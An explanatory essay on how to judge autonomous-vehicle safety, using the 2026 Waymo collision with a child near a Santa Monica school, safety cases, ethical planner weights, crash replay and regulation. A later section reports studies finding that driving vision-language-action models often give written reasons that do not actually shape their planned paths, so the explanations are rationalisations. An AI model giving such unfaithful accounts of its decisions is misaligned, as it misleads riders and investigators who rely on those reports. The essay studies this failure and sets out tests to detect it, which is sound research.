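The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the crash, which happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away from an approaching Waymo vehicle, and crossed quickly between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo vehicle, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph. It braked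 but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6. Skeptic treats the crash as a test of whether the technology reduces harm, and on that question Waymo's comparison favours the vehicle.

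Phil Koopman prefers a comparison with a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the surroundings. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) sets out his objection that, with children on the pavements, a crossing guard and double-parked cars, a careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran out. Waymo's model can't test this because it starts with the human in "this same situation", already travelling at 17 mph, and compares only what happens next.

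Waymo's three speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the approach speed affected the impact speed. If the model driver and the Waymo vehicle both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the driver must start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the vehicle to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. With those two braking points held fixed, we can calculate both impact speeds for any slower approach.

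| Approach speed | Impact speed if the driver brakes when the Waymo vehicle did | Impact speed if the driver brakes 0.3 seconds later, like the model human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

On these figures, a person with ordinary reactions who approached at 12 mph would have done better than the Waymo vehicle did at 17 mph. The Waymo vehicle would have stopped in time from about 16 mph. The calculation assumes that the girl steps out when the car is at the same point on the road, whatever its speed. It may understate the benefit of going slower, because she came from the vehicle's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she might have been clear if it had arrived a moment later.

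Waymo and Koopman can therefore both be right. The vehicle reacted faster than an attentive person would have, and a more cautious approach would probably have prevented the collision. The vehicle's speed of 17 mph was below the 25 mph limit where the crash happened, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concludes that the vehicle was probably speeding moments before the crash. That doesn't follow from the published facts, since the vehicle had just turned at a stop sign, and gentle acceleration would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph after it left the zone.

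Federal investigators are asking a question close to Koopman's. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to examine whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It also planned to examine how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits, and what the vehicle did after the impact. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary facts in March. Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's evaluation in November 2026 but reported no outcome.

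The Michigan competency test shares the limitation of Waymo's comparison. Liu and colleagues first measured the speed the Tesla chose, 20 mph, and then generated test cases to suit it. A car that approached a crossing too fast would get different cases, which would leave out any that its higher speed had made impossible to survive. The Driving Intelligence Test is better in this respect because the vehicle drives whole laps, so a reckless approach can end in a crash.

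### Can anyone specify a careful driver in advance?

Changing Lanes treats Koopman's standard quite sympathetically, comparing it to what people expect of bus and taxi drivers, but argues that it is hard to apply to a machine. Two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong. Courts judge them afterwards, when someone can always say the driver should have gone slower. Developers need to know the standard beforehand, and no vehicle can meet it if every crash counts as proof of too little caution.

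The newsletter responds that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious before the crash. It proposes explicit requirements for places where the need for caution is easy to specify, such as school zones and construction sites. Elsewhere, regulators would require companies to disclose what happened, but would commit in advance to not treating a bad outcome as proof of fault.

A rule about hidden pedestrians can be precise. Suppose a regulator requires vehicles to be able to stop for anyone who steps out 5 metres ahead. With a reaction time of half a second and the same braking as before, the braking formula gives a top speed of about 12 mph, or about 9 mph if the distance is 3 metres. Deciding where the rule applies is harder. Applying it beside every parked car would make vehicles crawl through most cities, but applying it only beside schools would leave children without its protection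 everywhere else. Choosing the distance and the places means trading delay against risk, just as setting the weights in a cost function does.

Changing Lanes warns that a stricter standard could lead companies to keep their vehicles out of busy streets, where any single crash would be hard to defend, and that average drivers would go on hurting people while developers worked to meet it. It presents the second problem as the hardest to dismiss. But the same reasoning would justify any vehicle that is safer than the average driver, however it behaves around children, and Changing Lanes suggests that regulators would probably not accept that. Both problems are reasons to use the careful-driver standard to decide what a company must fix, but to be more hesitant to make it a condition for operating at all.

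### Replaying fatal crashes

Researchers can also take crashes that humans had and, in simulation, replace a human driver with an autonomous vehicle. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues did this for the 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When Waymo's software replaced the driver who had not started the crash, it avoided 82 per cent of the crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe.

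The method gives detailed evidence about choices because each simulation recreates a situation known to be deadly. Many of the human drivers had been speeding, which Waymo's software doesn't do, so a vehicle that drove the same route might have reached the spot at a different time and met nobody. The researchers therefore lined up its path with the human driver's, so that a similar collision would follow unless the software acted to avoid it. This makes the test harder and more informative than one that counts it as a success when the vehicle avoids a crash only by arriving at a different time.

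Lundgren argues that the fair comparison is with a future human-driven car, fitted with alcohol locks and speed limiters, and this argument also applies to the selection of crashes. A city choosing its next generation of vehicles learns little from a crash that an alcohol lock would have prevented, because both options would avoid it. On this view, researchers should leave such crashes out, or at least report the remaining ones separately. The results would then show how the software compares with sober, attentive drivers who keep to the speed limit, a comparison that crash rates can't provide.

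Whether this criticism holds depends on which cars people buy. If most new cars are still sold without alcohol locks, the drivers a fleet replaces will include drunk ones, and the full set of 72 crashes is the right one for estimating how many lives the fleet would save over the next few years. The narrower set is better for judging how well the software drives.

Researchers could also test a model human driver in the situations where autonomous vehicles fail, to cover mistakes that only the software would make. Waymo did this for one crash, in Santa Monica, and the result favoured the company. The result would probably be unfavourable for the flooded road in San Antonio, where an attentive driver who saw the water had good reason to stop. A fair set of cases would include both, and someone other than the company should choose them. All of Scanlon's co-authors worked at Waymo.

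### Training to the test

Any fixed set of scenarios loses value once developers know what is in it. A company could tune its planner until it passed all 14 Michigan exercises, and the planner might be no better at other scenarios. Liu and colleagues make the Driving Intelligence Test harder to prepare for by varying the traffic at random on every lap, but developers can still practise for it because the traffic simulator is open source. A planner trained in the simulator for long enough could learn the simulated drivers' habits, including the kinds of mistakes the researchers programmed them to make. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often, though outsiders would find secret scenarios harder to criticise.

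Passing a staged test shows little about why a vehicle acted as it did, even if its developer did not tune it to the test. Testers can rule out some explanations by changing one feature of the scene at a time. If a vehicle slows beside a van and a market stall but not beside a low wall, it is probably responding to places where a person could be hidden. But no series of such tests could distinguish between two developers who chose the same weights for different reasons.

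A staged test can expose a fault without identifying its cause, as one of Autoware's faults shows. While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction and blocked traffic. From the outside, the cause could have been excessive caution, a misread signal or a control failure. Liu and colleagues analysed the fault further and found that the prediction software did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive straight through. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

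## What can design records, logs and safety cases show?

Autoware's developers had explained in the manual why their software might stop in the middle of a junction, so a reader could have predicted that fault without a test. Other evidence about how a vehicle works internally comes from the data it stores as it drives and, in some newer models, from explanations that the software writes. Each kind of evidence covers different layers of a decision.

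| Evidence | Layers it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Any layer the developer describes, including choices made before release | Whether the description fits the vehicle |
| Code of a planner with stated weights | Options, weights and rules | Whether the planner's risk estimates are accurate |
| Event logs | Perception and predictions, plus options and scores if the software stores them | What the vehicle would have done if something had been different |
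| Replay with one factor changed | The layer that contains the factor | Why the developers built it that way |
| Written explanation from the software | None reliably, on present evidence | Whether the stated reason affected the path |

### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims about a vehicle, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence is good enough. Developers split large claims into smaller ones until they can support each one directly with evidence.

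Suppose a company claims that its vehicle can stop for anyone who steps out from a hiding place 5 metres ahead. By the earlier braking calculation, it must then travel at no more than about 12 mph. An invented fragment of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises places where a person could be hidden | It marked 99.9 per cent of such places in 50,000 recorded scenes | Do the scenes include market stalls? |
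| The planner then keeps the speed below 12 mph | The limit in the planner's code, and logs of 10,000 passes | Can another instruction override the limit? |
| The vehicle reacts within half a second and brakes firmly | Track tests | Did the company test on wet roads? |

The argument is that the vehicle will stop in time if all three claims are true. A reviewer who finds only parked vehicles among the 50,000 scenes can discover planner D's weakness before it encounters a market stall. The second question would also have been useful for reviewing Waymo's school-bus software, in which one instruction overrode another.

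### Who decides what "safe" means?

UL 4600 is a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, and Phil Koopman led its drafting. It lists many topics that a safety case should address, but it does not set a maximum crash rate.

Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case itself defines what is acceptable. The company that writes the case therefore decides what it has to prove. If it chose "fewer injuries than average drivers cause" as its standard, it could support its main claim without showing how the vehicle divides risk between passengers and cyclists.

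UL 4600 is broader than the older standard ISO 26262, which covers harm from malfunctions and tends to treat hazards one at a time. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 rests on the implicit assumption that a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. On that assumption, the one-second pause in Uber's test car was not a malfunction, because it was deliberate. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers incomplete specifications and the limits of the technology.

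Waymo has published the method behind its safety case, but not the complete case with its evidence. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or its operation in service. Outsiders can judge whether this structure is sensible, but not whether the evidence supports each claim. Koopman and Widen say that Waymo relies mainly on the comparison with human drivers when it presents its safety record to the public.

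### From a moral principle to a design requirement

Safety cases usually concern how much risk remains, but developers can use the same structure to justify how they divide that risk. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose an "ethics assurance case" for this purpose. The developer states its moral principles, shows that they suit the place where the vehicle will drive, turns them into design requirements and tests the result. After release, the developer monitors the vehicle for behaviour that conflicts with the principles.

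A "risk profile" links a principle to a design by stating which risks the developers will reduce first and which they will accept in exchange. Menon and Alexander use the example "avoid harming children". The matching risk profile puts risks to children first, and the design requirement is for components that are better at detecting children and distinguishing them from adults. Developers could improve detection by making the software more sensitive, but the vehicle would then brake more often for objects that aren't there. The company would have to justify this trade-off in writing.

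A written safety case can also expose a conflict between principles. In an earlier version of the paper, Menon and Alexander suggest that developers might favour children over adults when a crash is unavoidable. The German Ethics Commission's ban on distinguishing between people by age would forbid that. A reviewer could spot the conflict just by reading the safety case.

The template also lets companies record their motives. Menon and Alexander deliberately allow selfish ones, since the resulting behaviour may be acceptable even if the reason is not. One of their imagined companies protects children because it fears the publicity of being the first to injure one. Ethics assurance cases could therefore show that developers chose the same weights for different reasons, as long as those with selfish reasons admitted them.

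British law requires companies to make the risk from a system as low as reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet that requirement while dividing the risk differently. Menon and Alexander argue that companies should tell the public how they chose to divide it, so that pedestrians know whether a vehicle favours its passengers. They had not yet applied their template to a real vehicle, so it is unclear how often it would expose a questionable choice.

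### Reading a trade-off from the weights

A planner with explicit weights allows an inspector to check such a choice in the code. The "ethical" planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built defines each person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. It then compares the remaining paths on comfort, progress and this cost:

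risk cost = (w₁ × average risk) + (w₂ × average difference between people's risks) + (w₃ × worst possible harm) − (w₁ × responsibility discount)

The first three terms represent total risk, equal treatment and concern for the worst-off. The last term, responsibility, gives less weight to a person's risk if that person helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues did not test this term, because the other road users in their simulation did not react to the vehicle. They gave the principles equal weight as an illustration and left the final weights to public debate.

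An inspector can put invented numbers into this formula. Suppose a vehicle with one occupant is overtaking a cyclist, nobody is to blame for the danger, and the worst possible harm is the same on every path.

| Path | Occupant's risk (per million) | Cyclist's risk (per million) | Average | Difference | Cost with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
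| Leave more room, nearer oncoming traffic | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pass just as close, then drift towards oncoming traffic | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The planner leaves the cyclist more room, although this raises the total risk from 10 to 12 per million. Many people would consider that fair. But if a parked car rules out that path, the planner chooses drifting over passing close because drifting makes the two people's risks more equal, even though it raises the occupant's risk and does not lower the cyclist's.

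Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, the planner avoids the problem only if the weight on equal treatment is less than half the weight on total risk. In practice, the comfort and progress terms might stop the vehicle from drifting, and the choice may rarely arise. Even so, an inspector can find the flaw with a few lines of arithmetic, while a difference of two in a million would be too small to detect in a crash count.

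The code can also show whether the planner complies with a ban on weighing people by age or gender. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula uses speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but has no term for age or gender.

To establish whether the vehicle treats people equally on the road, an inspector needs evidence about its predictions as well as the weights in the planner's formula. The planner gets its collision probabilities from a neural network that predicts how others will move. If the network underestimates how far cyclists swerve, the vehicle will pass too close to them even though the formula gives their risk full weight.

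### When training sets the weights

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a similar measure of risk in a different way. Their system, EthicAR, has a neural network that chooses a target speed and position, and a conventional planner that turns these into a path. They train the network by reinforcement learning to do two things:

maximise the expected reward for driving well

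while keeping the expected ethical cost ≤ a set limit

An inspector can read the cost function and the limit. But training adjusts the size of the penalty for ethical cost, so the inspector can't read the final trade-off from the code.

The limit also applies to an average, so it has the same problem as crash rates. Suppose the limit is 1 unit of ethical cost per trip. A network could incur 0.5 units on each of 99 ordinary trips and 50 units on one unusual trip, and still average 0.995. Li and Okhrin repeat high-risk moments more often during training so that the network learns from them. This should help, but it still doesn't limit the ethical cost in every situation.

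In favour of learning, Li and Okhrin argue that planners like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues need careful tuning and depend on predefined policies. The levelling-down example supports this argument, because weights that looked reasonable led to an unreasonable choice. But Li and Okhrin accept that explicit planners offer safety guarantees that engineers can verify. A developer who gives up explicit weights may get better driving, but inspectors then have to infer the trade-offs from how the vehicle drives.

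### Logs and replay

A log can show what the software calculated on a particular occasion. Uber's car had stored its data, so the NTSB could describe how the software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. An ordinary event data recorder would not have been enough, since it saves only a few seconds of information such as speed and braking. To explain a planner's choice, investigators also need the objects the software detected, the movements it predicted, the paths it generated and the score it gave each path.

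Waymo's recall report on the flooded-road incident in San Antonio leaves open whether the planner never generated a full stop as an option or generated one and ranked it too low. A log would settle this if it recorded the candidate paths and their scores, but not if it recorded only the chosen path.

Engineers can then use replay to test what caused a decision. They first rerun the recorded scene unchanged to confirm that the software makes the same decision, and then rerun it with one change. For example, if the planner had generated a full stop as an option but not chosen it, they could lower the penalty for stopping on a fast road. If the vehicle then stopped before the water, the original penalty had kept it from stopping.

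Replay works best for the first moments after the change. Once the vehicle takes a different path, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would have responded. Replay is also less informative for an end-to-end planner, which may have no separate steps to examine.

### Do a model's explanations match its driving?

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they produce a path. Riders may like these explanations. Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi riders in China for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* and found that the riders wanted feedback explaining what the vehicle was doing.

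A model may give a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that some models derive the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, so the explanation is a rationalisation.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four research models. They kept the camera images the same, edited the model's written reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, to account for sensitivity to wording alone, and compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

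They also checked whether a model that wrote that it would move left or right planned a path that ended on that side.

| Model | Effect of writing in a wrong decision (% of camera effect) | Effect of deleting the text (% of camera effect) | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| ORION | About 0% | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
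| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | About 0% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's explanations usually matched its path, but deleting an explanation changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. The explanations and paths probably agree mostly because both come from the same information. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its explanations, but the direction stated in them predicted its path no better than chance.

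Two features of the experiment may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. First, blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so even an appropriate response to a new instruction could look small by comparison. Inserting a wrong decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average, which might be all that "nudge left" requires. Second, the direction test used only the path's endpoint, so a small nudge left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

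Manalu and colleagues also edited important objects out of the images. The models' explanations no longer mentioned those objects, which is evidence that the explanations depend on the images. But the new paths did not always match the new explanations.

Other experiments also found a loose connection:

- Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models with and without written reasoning on about 50,000 driving samples. Removing the reasoning hardly changed their planning scores, whereas removing information about the vehicle's own motion and route lowered the scores sharply. A model with no camera images and no reasoning did as well as the full one, or better.
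- Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the vehicle and what would happen if something changed. The best answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Across the models, correct answers and accurate paths were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.1.

The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with only 13 models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Chembu and colleagues also swapped the explanations in a single scene and found that Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found some effect for the same model using several hundred scenes, so their result is more reliable.

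Part of the problem may lie in the training data. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes how its developers produce explanations for recorded driving. They work out what the vehicle did, ask several language models why, and select the reason that best fits the scene. The same movement can have different causes, so they have to infer the reason. A model trained this way learns to give a likely reason for a movement, which may not be the human driver's actual reason.

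Developers may be able to make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that truthfully reflects how the model chose. They trained a second model to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the reasoning and the path, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. The driving model's faithfulness score was 4 and 18 per cent higher than with two other training methods, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare changes in a scene. But the researchers acknowledge that a model can give perfectly consistent explanations while choosing its path some other way.

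These are research models, so the numbers don't show how often a commercial robotaxi's explanations would be wrong, but they are enough to show that investigators should treat a written explanation as a hypothesis. For example, if the explanation is that the car slowed for a pedestrian, investigators can remove the pedestrian from the software's input and check whether the car still slows.

### What regulators require

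US federal regulation has long relied on companies to certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, without prior approval. Koopman and Widen note that these standards mostly test conventional safety features rather than automated driving. States separately control testing, deployment and passenger services. At the federal level, most public evidence about the vehicles' decisions comes after something has gone wrong, as Waymo's recall reports about school buses and flooding did.

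Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system for authorising vehicles before they drive themselves on public roads. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety improves overall. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than Waymo's average-driver benchmark. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to give false safety information or withhold safety information in certain circumstances, which gives them a strong reason to make written claims accurate. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

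Under the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, authorities examine the manufacturer's documents, audit how it manages safety, and test the vehicle. The manufacturer must also report on safety after release. United Nations guidelines from 2024 take a similar approach, as does a binding regulation that a UN working party had drafted by early 2026.

German law goes furthest in regulating how a vehicle makes decisions. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has barred a driverless vehicle's system from weighing people by personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone's life. To enforce this rule, an authority has to examine the system's design or simulate the choice.

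### Secrecy, paperwork and misleading weights

Companies have reason to keep their designs private, because competitors could copy a planner and pedestrians who knew exactly when a vehicle would yield might step out in front of it. Confidential inspection solves much of this problem, but the public then has to trust the inspectors. Under Menon and Alexander's proposal, a company could keep its code private and still state publicly that it gives a cyclist's risk the same weight as a passenger's.

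A more serious worry is that a safety case can persuade people without being true. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from British defence standards, and autonomous vehicle developers could make the same mistake, especially if a good crash record reassures them.

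Better paperwork alone won't prevent this. Reviewers need to choose claims the company did not expect them to check, and test those claims on the vehicle. For the claim about hidden pedestrians, they could stage the market-stall test without warning the company.

An inspector could check the weights a company says its planner uses by staging passes beside a parked van and comparing the vehicle's path with the one that those weights and the logged risk estimates imply. If the two paths differ, the company has described the planner wrongly. If they match but the vehicle still passes too fast, the inspector should check whether the vehicle's estimate of the chance that someone will step out is too low.
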